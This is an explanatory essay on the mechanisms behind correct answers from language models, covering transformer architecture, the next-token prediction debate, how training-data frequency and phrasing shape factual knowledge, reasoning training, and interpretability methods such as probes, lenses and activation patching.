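# Why language models get answers right: the mechanisms behind correct outputs

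## What is there to explain when a language model answers correctly?

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers first train the models on enormous amounts of human writing, and in that stage nobody marks which sentences are true. The finished systems still answer many questions correctly, and researchers can only partly explain how. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wrote that the mechanisms are "for the most part" unknown.

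Current language models easily complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but it is still not obvious what an explanation of this would look like.

### From text to a next token

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, so the model receives tokens rather than letters. Each token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which may reach the model as "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. For the France prompt, "Paris" should get a large share, but "a" and "known" get some too, since either could lead to a true sentence. The probability given to "Paris" is the probability that this token comes next in the text, not the probability that Paris is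 the capital.

The model outputs only a list of probabilities. To produce text, a second program picks a token (the most probable one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) insists on distinguishing the bare model, which does nothing until someone runs it, from the chatbot built around it.

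*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "next-token prediction." In training, the model receives real text up to some point, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. In use, the model's own earlier output becomes part of its input. Developers of modern assistants add further training that rewards whole answers, but these systems still write one token at a time.

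A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it may not answer questions at all. For her 2026 column in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019, and it continued the sentence with made-up political history. The France example is an unfinished sentence because even a base model's most likely continuation of such a sentence can be the answer.

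### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture. A transformer keeps a list of numbers at each token position, known as the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. At the start, the list at the position of "is" holds nothing about France. Every layer then adds to it twice. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the step, with some technical details left out, as

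$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention heads add and $f_i^{l}$ is what the MLP layer adds.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a "query" from the current position and a "key" from each position it can draw on, and the match between query and key determines how much weight each position gets. The head adds a weighted mix of "values", a third set of numbers computed from those positions, to the current position. Queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, while values determine what gets moved, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses this division to analyze heads. An MLP layer transforms what is already at a single position, so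 information about "France" can reach the position of "is" only through attention.

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $L$ into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{L_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{L_v}}$$

If "Paris" had a logit of 12 and "a" had 8 (invented figures), "Paris" would be about 55 times as probable. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out that the logit for "Paris" is a sum of contributions from the heads and MLP layers, since they all write by addition. A researcher can therefore ask how much one head raised that logit. The sum doesn't show how the parts worked together, because what a late layer adds depends on what earlier layers wrote.

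None of this is specific to capitals or countries. With different weights, the same architecture could output "Lyon" or nonsense. Whatever connects France to Paris is in the weights, which were learned during training rather than written by hand.

### What "it predicts the next token" leaves open

Very different machines can predict the next token, so the task alone doesn't explain why a language model outputs "Paris", though people often offer it as the explanation. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recounts that Claude Shannon set up the same prediction problem in 1948 with a look-up table that stored how often each character followed a given run of characters. A similar table of word sequences could return "Paris" just by looking up "The capital of France is".

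The table fails soon after that, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token contexts, and almost none of them occurs in any training text. A model that responds sensibly to a new ten-token prompt must be doing something other than looking up the whole prompt, and the name of the task doesn't describe what the model does instead.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the point by separating the process that shaped a system from what runs inside it afterwards. It answers readers of Piper's column who had objected that later training only adds layers to a machine that still predicts tokens underneath. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is carrying the one, not thinking about reproduction. At a lower level, according to a theory called predictive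 coding, brains learn by predicting their next sensory input, but the person is still just doing arithmetic. Text prediction likewise shaped a model's weights, which may implement whatever procedure helped predict text.

The essay's best evidence is a case from Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is literally next-token prediction, since the line break is itself a token. The researchers found a mechanism that nobody could have inferred from the training objective: the model represents quantities such as the position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and in effect compares them by rotating the curves.

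That finding supports the argument more strongly than the analogy with evolution does. The analogy shows that a mechanism can differ from the objective that produced it, so we can't conclude that a model only predicts tokens just because it was trained to predict them. But the analogy can't show what the mechanism is. The essay's further claim that a model's insides probably look like a world model, an internal representation of the state of what the text describes, needs its own evidence.

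Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply an older framework from cognitive science, the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. Next-token prediction describes the problem, so it belongs to the first level. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, objects that the levels overlap when applied to language models, and that researchers have to defend where they draw the borders. That is a fair complaint about the lower two levels, but naming the task still doesn't tell us what steps the model uses to perform it.

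The opposing, deflationary view holds that a description of the task already covers what matters. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a user who enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets the reply "Neil Armstrong" has really asked which words are likely to follow that sequence in the vast body of public English text. The same account would apply to the answer "Paris". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly proposes that where people see reasoning, the system is modelling the distribution of word forms and repeatedly putting out likely next words. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) goes further and derives limits from the task. It argues that because each token depends only on earlier tokens, a model has no mechanism for planning or look-ahead within a forward pass, and any appearance of one repeats patterns from the training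 data.

An experiment contradicts this last inference. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found internal activity representing "rabbit", the word that would end the second line, at the line break before that line. Suppressing that activity, or adding activity for another word, changed how likely the various endings were. They studied one model and found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. But even one case shows that a model writing one token at a time can compute something about a later token during a forward pass.

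Shanahan's position is harder to fault, partly because it claims less. In his 2024 note, he rejects the reading that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor, and says it would have been better to write that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction than "reduced to" it. He still urges caution about words like "belief", but someone could accept that caution in full and still want to know how the model produced the answer "Paris".

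Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask the reader to imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict next tokens, but only the baseball model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. Their shared task can't account for this difference. A deflationist can correctly reply that the training data differ. That explains which subjects a model is good at, but not how it gets from a question to an answer.

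Knowing that a language model is trained to predict the next token helps predict where its accuracy will be high or low. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and others, who reasoned from the training objective that models should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. As they predicted, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore go too far in *Deflating Deflationism* when they also argue that "it's just predicting the next token" predicts nothing in advance because it fits any output. However, that description doesn't explain how GPT-4 arrived at its answers.

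### Three separate questions

The question "Why did the model say Paris?" can mean at least three things: why training produced a model that gets this right, which computation produced the answer in this forward pass, and why the answer agrees with the world. Researchers easily confuse these questions. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, finds that the field draws on studies of mechanism, training dynamics and statistical learning theory without a clear account of how their explanations differ.

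Training led the language model to answer "Paris" because many documents link France, capital and Paris, and each one nudged the weights towards that continuation. This would be true whether the model learned something like a table entry or a general procedure for capitals. Telling those apart requires looking at the computation. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Carl Craver between a model that only describes inputs and outputs and one that identifies the parts, what they do and how they are organised. "Given this prompt, it outputs Paris" is a description in Craver's sense. An explanation would name the attention heads and MLP layers that produced the answer and show what happens when someone interferes with them.

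Even a complete account of the computation would not explain why the answer is true. If France moved its capital to Lyon tomorrow, the model would perform the same computation and still answer "Paris", but the answer would be false. The account also needs a fact from outside the network, which is that people who lived in a world where Paris was the capital wrote the training text, and they mostly got this point right. Shanahan gives a related example in which a model, asked where Frodo Baggins returned after the destruction of the ring, answers "the Shire". The bare prediction task does not distinguish this answer from the one about Neil Armstrong, although only the Armstrong answer reports a fact about the real world.

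Arithmetic is different because a network that carries out a correct method of addition will get a sum right even if nobody has ever written it down. In that case, the computation explains most of why the answer is true. How much the mechanism explains, and how much the reliability of the source text explains, will vary with the kind of question.

### Right and wrong answers come from one network

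A transformer uses the same machinery to produce true and false outputs. Attention heads, MLP layers, logits and softmax produce both the correct "Paris" and GPT-2's invented history. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku has circuits (connected components that carry out a task together) that track whether the model has the relevant knowledge, but these circuits also consist of ordinary components and affect the output through the same logits.

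Errors are easier to notice, but correct answers need explaining too, because they don't happen by default. A random pick from 50,000 tokens would produce "Paris" about once in 50,000 tries. Bender argues that claims about a system's capabilities have no support without a theory of how the system, as built, produces the expected outputs more often than chance. That seems too strict, since a well-made test can establish that a model gets things right before anyone knows how. But the requirement is hard to improve on as a description of what an explanation of success has to contain.

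Explaining a model's errors doesn't necessarily explain its correct answers. GPT-4 gave the right count for 97% of lists with 30 letters, but only 17% of lists with 29. The rarity of "29" in text accounts for the drop, but not for the 97%. Perhaps GPT-4 really counted, and a bias towards common numbers then spoiled some of the results. Or perhaps it made a rough estimate and gave a common number, which happened to be right when the list had 30 letters. Both explanations fit the two figures, but in the second, the same bias caused both the failures and the successes.

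Something like the second story probably holds for a riddle that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss in *Deflating Deflationism*. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his injured son says "that boy is my son". Models reliably gave the expected answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024 they also gave this answer when the user had changed the story so that the mother died. A single learned association would produce both the right answer to the first version and the wrong answer to the second.

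In other cases, the cause of the error is unrelated to the cause of success. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", and tokenization is a good explanation, because the model receives the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than separate letters. But a model that counts correctly may receive the same three tokens. Knowing why other models failed then makes its success more puzzling, and that success needs a separate explanation.

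## Why does training on text prediction produce correct answers?

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad each prediction was. For a language model, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a document reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25. The loss at that token is $-\ln 0.25$, or about 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11.

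Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, add this loss up over every token of every document. For a collection $D$ of documents, the total is

$$\text{total loss} = \sum_{d \in D}\;\sum_{k} -\ln p_\theta(\text{token } k \text{ of } d \mid \text{all earlier tokens of } d)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If the document had read "The capital of France is Lyon", the same algorithm would have made "Lyon" more probable.

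### What the loss rewards

Suppose 90 of every 100 documents continue the sentence with "Paris" and 10 with "Lyon". A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 is closer to the truth, but its average loss is 0.47 because its loss on each "Lyon" is much higher. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each city appears in the text, even though some of the documents are wrong.

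A model trained to match text can give more reliable answers than the text itself. Suppose 90% of the training documents that name the capital of France say "Paris" and the rest are wrong. A model that matches those proportions will still answer "Paris" every time if the most probable token is always chosen. "Paris" could be the most probable answer with only 30% of the documents if the rest were spread thinly over fifty other cities. This can fail when many people make the same mistake. TruthfulQA, a 2022 test built around popular misconceptions, found that models repeat falsehoods that are common among humans.

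Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours correct answers beyond what their frequency explains. Small transformers were trained on text in which each of 5,000 mathematical problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would split the probability evenly between the correct solution and all the wrong solutions the error generator could have written, taken together. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution 59%, while the smaller ones did not favour it. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got about half at every size. When solutions following the false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model favoured the false solution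 in 72% of pairs.

Training favoured true answers only slightly, and this effect disappeared when the false answers were consistent with one another. Krestnikov had suspected that training favours true answers because they are easier to compress, but two experiments designed to show this failed to do so, and the paper now treats the idea only as motivation.

Knowing what is true can also lower the loss on text that is false. If a page says that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that registers the claim as false can raise the probability that the page will go on to call the Earth flat. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked this out for an artificial language in which every text contains two statements. In a share $\rho$ of the texts both statements are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that has memorised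 the correct facts but ignores the first statement can give the second correct fact a probability of only about $\rho$. If it uses the first statement to infer which kind of text it is reading, its loss on the second falls by

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

The entropy of whether a text is true is 0.69 nats when half the texts are true and 0.06 nats when 99% are. Small transformers trained on a mix of true and false texts first memorised the facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones internally.

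Real text seems to provide a weaker version of the same incentive. In a collection of news articles whose annotators had marked whether each event happened, about 2% of the mentions were definitely false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. "True" in the artificial language also means only "usual in the training data", but the result still explains how a model could learn to distinguish true statements from false ones without being trained to state the truth. What the model learns also makes it less likely to produce a correct continuation after a false sentence.

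### How often a fact appears

The capital of France appears constantly on the web, but most knowledge appears only rarely in training text, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. To measure how this affects accuracy, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of that year, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

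Difficulty doesn't seem to explain why models do worse on questions about rare facts, since people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on these questions. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell, and it fell most where many documents had been removed. The document counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the team checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

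The pattern also holds in newer models. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that nanochat, a small open model, was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on questions whose answers appeared in one to five. But frequency doesn't fully determine which facts a model knows. The models in *LMEnt* (2025) learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times.

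*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes further retraining experiments from 2025 and 2026. Removing or anonymising mentions of a person or place suppresses the learning of facts about it. Yet models sometimes recall a fact even when no document that the researchers could match contains both parts of it. One of the teams attributes this to transfer from related facts and to a general tendency to give certain answers, so a model can evidently be right about something it never read.

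A model can even use frequency in place of knowledge. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that in an early stage of training, the open model OLMo-2 1B compared countries by area, or universities by founding year, mainly according to how often their names occurred. Large countries are presumably mentioned more often than small ones, so this shortcut would often give the right answer.

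Language models probably have enough capacity to store rare facts, even when they fail to learn them. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates from controlled experiments that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In the same work, models stored considerably more when each training text began with the name of its website, apparently because they learned which sites were rich in facts.

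### How many ways a text puts a fact

A model can memorise a sentence perfectly and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* using six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model on all the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

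With one biography per person, the model reproduced the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. With five biographies per person, which gave the same facts as the single biography but in different words and sentence orders, it answered 96.6%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. In the single-biography model, a probe placed just after a person's name could almost never identify the employer. A probe could do so only when placed just before the employer appeared in the biography. The model had learned something like "born on this date, studied at this university, therefore works at Meta", which is useless when a question supplies only the name. When the order and wording varied, that chain of cues no longer predicted the text, and the model tied each fact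 to the name instead. A probe could then identify the employer right after the name.

Training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one biography. This may partly explain why models trained on the web can answer questions about obscure people.

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) found a similar effect with real facts about films and their directors: the more phrasings of each fact GPT-2 saw, the better it answered questions about films left out of its question-answering training. Lee and colleagues asked which kind of variety helps most. They continued training OLMo-2 models on 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical cases, and compared repeating or paraphrasing the documents with rewriting them as textbook chapters, blog posts, and questions and answers, keeping the total amount of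 text the same. In the test closest to ordinary training, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was as follows:

| Training text | Facts stated in the source | Inferences from the source |
|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Only the rewritten forms | 42.3% | 50.9% |

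The rewritten forms helped even though they contained the answers' exact phrases less often than the originals did. But a model trained only on these forms was worse at completing near-verbatim sentences from the source, and the smallest model gained little from them. Paraphrasing helped only when the training algorithm adjusted the weights after small batches of text, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about its value.

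*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, describes presenting the same knowledge in diverse forms instead of training repeatedly on identical text, and attributes the same principle to the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), varied wording brought accuracy on single-fact questions close to perfect, but accuracy on questions that required chaining two or three facts stayed at chance unless the original training text had included examples of such chaining.

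### Facts and procedures

A sum like (7 − 4) × 7 may or may not occur somewhere in the training text, but a model could also learn how to do it from other sums. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to tell these cases apart in two of the company Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Their tool, the influence function, estimates how an answer's log-probability would change if one document counted slightly more in training:

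$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the answer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on document $x$. Each $\nabla_\theta$ lists how a quantity changes as each weight changes, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, which determines how far the weights would move. A document scores high if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable. Retraining the model without a document would measure that document's effect directly, but doing so for millions of documents would take too much compute.

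For each model, the team ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the model's answer to each of 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. They found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. These low figures weren't due to answers missing from the sample, because the researchers found steps of the solution in lower-ranked documents for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions.

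The documents that ranked high for the mathematical questions often described the method. For questions that asked for the slope of a line between two points, documents that gave the formula or implemented it in code appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly did not share influential documents in this way.

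Sindlinger and colleagues tested how reliable such scores are. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction, so they knew which text had taught it, then checked whether influence functions identified that text. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the target fact or construction, and the proportion that did varied with the setting. That weakens any conclusion drawn from an answer's absence from the 500 top-ranked examples. Ruis and colleagues also searched only a sample of the training text and left attention out of their calculation. The large difference between the two kinds of question is harder to dismiss, especially since *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites other tracing work with a similar contrast between memorised knowledge and more general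 support for reasoning.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that small transformers became better at particular reasoning tasks when they first trained on sequences generated by simple algorithms. Those sequences contained no facts about the world, so the models must have learned something other than facts from them.

### Likely answers are easier to get right

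The finding that GPT-4 counted 30 letters much better than 29 comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which tested the same idea on eleven tasks. One was rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was likely to occur in English and 13% when it was unlikely to, although decoding takes the same steps for both. Given the coded form of "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", it produced "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users".

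McCoy and colleagues derive the effect from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

When a network has learned a cipher imperfectly, it can't narrow a coded message down to one sentence, so the second factor, how likely a sentence is in general, gives the more ordinary candidates an advantage. This factor would make no difference if the network had learned the cipher perfectly, because only one sentence fits the message. The researchers claim only that GPT-4 should behave somewhat as if it calculated these two factors, not that it does calculate them.

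The model's bias toward likely text probably contributes to correct answers as well as errors. If the model decodes most of an ordinary sentence, it can use the statistics of English to fill in the rest. Most true answers to common questions are also likely text, so the bias usually helps there too.

Language models also tend to do better on common tasks. GPT-4 did well at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but much worse at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. McCoy and colleagues argue that the rare version is harder for language models, but they don't claim it is impossible.

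OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering, reduced these effects without removing them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1's accuracy on the ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The model handled rare tasks nearly as well as common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. Models have improved greatly since o1, so these percentages are out of date, but they show that the effect persisted after a change in training that made the model much better overall.

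### When correct prefixes teach a shortcut

Teacher forcing means training a model on real text instead of its own earlier output. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to plan.

Bachmann and Nagarajan are concerned with models that never learn to predict well. A more familiar argument is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each token wrong with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that such a model has still learned to predict well, and that a procedure for checking and backtracking could correct its mistakes.

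Their example is a map with several separate paths leading out from a central point. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the goal at the end of one path, and the model has to write out the route from the centre. A simple method is to start at the goal and trace the path backwards. But teacher forcing allows a shortcut, because once the correct first step is visible, every later step only requires looking up the next connection. The model learns this shortcut quickly, which leaves almost no training signal for learning the backward method. The first step still requires that method, but the loss on that one token doesn't reward partial progress towards it.

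Transformers trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 and a different kind of network called Mamba all failed in this way. They fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they did no better than choosing a path at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Writing the route backwards made the task learnable. Hiding the correct earlier steps during training also worked, but only on some of the easier maps.

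One defence of next-token prediction is that the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

$$P(r_1, r_2, \ldots) = \prod_i P(r_i \mid r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

A good enough predictor could therefore produce any text, including a well-planned one, but the existence of such a predictor doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

A better reply is that training adjusts the computation at each position for more than the next token. Attention lets later positions draw on earlier computations, so the loss on a later token adjusts those computations too, and preparing for later text can lower the loss. The rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku is consistent with this, although that model had also received further training after text prediction. On Bachmann and Nagarajan's maps, the shortcut removes the benefit of preparing. Theoretical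 work they discuss also shows that some problems with many steps become learnable through next-token prediction if the training text writes out the steps before the answer. Their maps leave out those steps, even though the first token of the answer depends on them.

So the failure is real, but it depends on the order in which information appears in the text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but have not tested, that it also affects story-writing, where an author may have to settle the backstory before writing a conflict that appears earlier in the text.

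### Training on whole answers

The later stages of training replace the loss with a different objective. The model writes a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the answer receives a score $R$, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the average score:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

In the imaginary collection where a tenth of the documents said "Lyon", the lowest loss required giving "Lyon" a probability of 0.1. If training instead scores "Paris" as 1 and any other answer as 0, the average score equals the probability of "Paris", so it is highest when that probability is 1. The best probability for a false answer no longer depends on how often it appears in the text. Developers usually also add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, so the text keeps some influence.

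How much this training improves accuracy depends on how answers are scored. If the score is based on human preferences, usually through a second model trained to predict them, a convincing false answer can score as well as a true one. Checkable rewards avoid this by comparing a final number with the known result or by running the model's code against tests. They work only where such a check exists, and if only the final answer is checked, a lucky guess receives the full score. Checkable rewards have also changed how models reason in writing before they answer.

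Scoring whole answers can strengthen only what the model already produces at least occasionally, because an answer the model never produces is never scored. Earlier training therefore limits what later training can achieve. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar limit with a different method, training on questions and answers. Models that had seen only one biography per person could not answer most questions about people whose biographies they could recite, even when the researchers tried larger models, more passes over the text and many settings for the later training.

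## How do researchers trace the computation behind an answer?

Researchers who have a model's weights can record every number it computes as it produces the answer "Paris". They can also change any of those numbers and rerun the rest of the model. But the numbers are hard to interpret because they have no labels. The 32-layer model Gaperon produces about 655,000 residual-stream values for a five-token prompt, and none of them obviously represents France.

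### Reading internal activity

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has registered the country by the time it processes "is". One way is to run the model on thousands of sentences about different countries, record the residual stream at one layer, and train a probe to tell the sentences about France from the rest. The simplest kind of probe computes

$$p(\text{France}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

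where $h$ is the recorded list of numbers, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the probe works on new sentences, the residual stream at that layer contains information about whether the sentence concerns France.

A probe can detect information about the prompt in a model's activity even if no later layer uses it. Imagine a residual stream of two numbers, both 1 for France and 0 for Italy, where later layers read only the first. A probe that reads the second number would always be right, yet changing that number would never change the model's answer.

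*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to register the people's emotions. One way to guard against such false findings in AI research is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model.

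The logit lens requires no training. It converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer into token probabilities, using the step that the model normally applies after its last layer. If "Paris" is the most probable token after layer 20 of 32, the residual stream already contains the answer in the form that the output step needs. Readings from early layers are often nonsense because the method assumes that every layer represents a concept with the same pattern of numbers.

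In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for changes between layers, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

$$J_\ell=\underset{\text{prompts},\;t'\ge t}{\text{average}}\;\Big[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\Big]$$

The derivative in the brackets is a table, called a Jacobian matrix. It gives the amount by which each number in the final residual stream at position $t'$ would change if someone slightly changed each number at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The average covers many starting positions $t$, each paired with itself and every later position $t'$, in 1,000 prompts resembling ordinary training text. To read a piece of activity $h_\ell$, the researcher multiplies it by this average table and applies the usual output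 step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and $W_U$ converts them into one logit per token. The result is a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model write, immediately or later.

The derivative on a single prompt would mix a general tendency to say "Paris" with effects specific to how that sentence uses "Paris". Averaging over many prompts keeps mostly the general tendency. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model wrote only the numbers. But the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the output.

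The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly unintelligible in roughly the first third of the layers. Because it measures effects on the output, its readings are more closely connected to the model's behaviour than a probe's are. But these effects are averaged over other prompts, so researchers have to test separately whether the activity matters for a particular answer. Gurnee and colleagues did this by swapping the strengths of two words in the lens and running the remaining layers. They used this method to study reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

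Some positions in the text produce very noisy derivatives that spoil the average. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* that October, therefore sorts the activity at each layer into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. The new lens also uses a different rule for tracing effects backwards through the network and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did, though they present the work as preliminary. By the end of November, mischief (2026) had drawn a family tree of the lens variants in *the logit lens zoo*.

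### Changing the activity

The most direct way to test whether a component matters is to switch it off, or ablate it. If ablating an attention head makes "Paris" much less probable, the model relied on that head's output. But setting the output to zero can put the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, so the answer may change only because the model has been disrupted. Many researchers prefer mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over many prompts. This removes the information specific to France but keeps the head's usual contribution.

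Activation patching asks a narrower question by comparing two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on both and measures the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose, with invented numbers, that this difference is +4 on the France prompt and −3 on the Italy prompt. The researcher then runs the Italy prompt again, but replaces the output of one component with its output from the France run. If the difference rises to +2.6, the share of the effect that the patch restores is

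$$\frac{2.6-(-3)}{4-(-3)}=\frac{5.6}{7}=0.8$$

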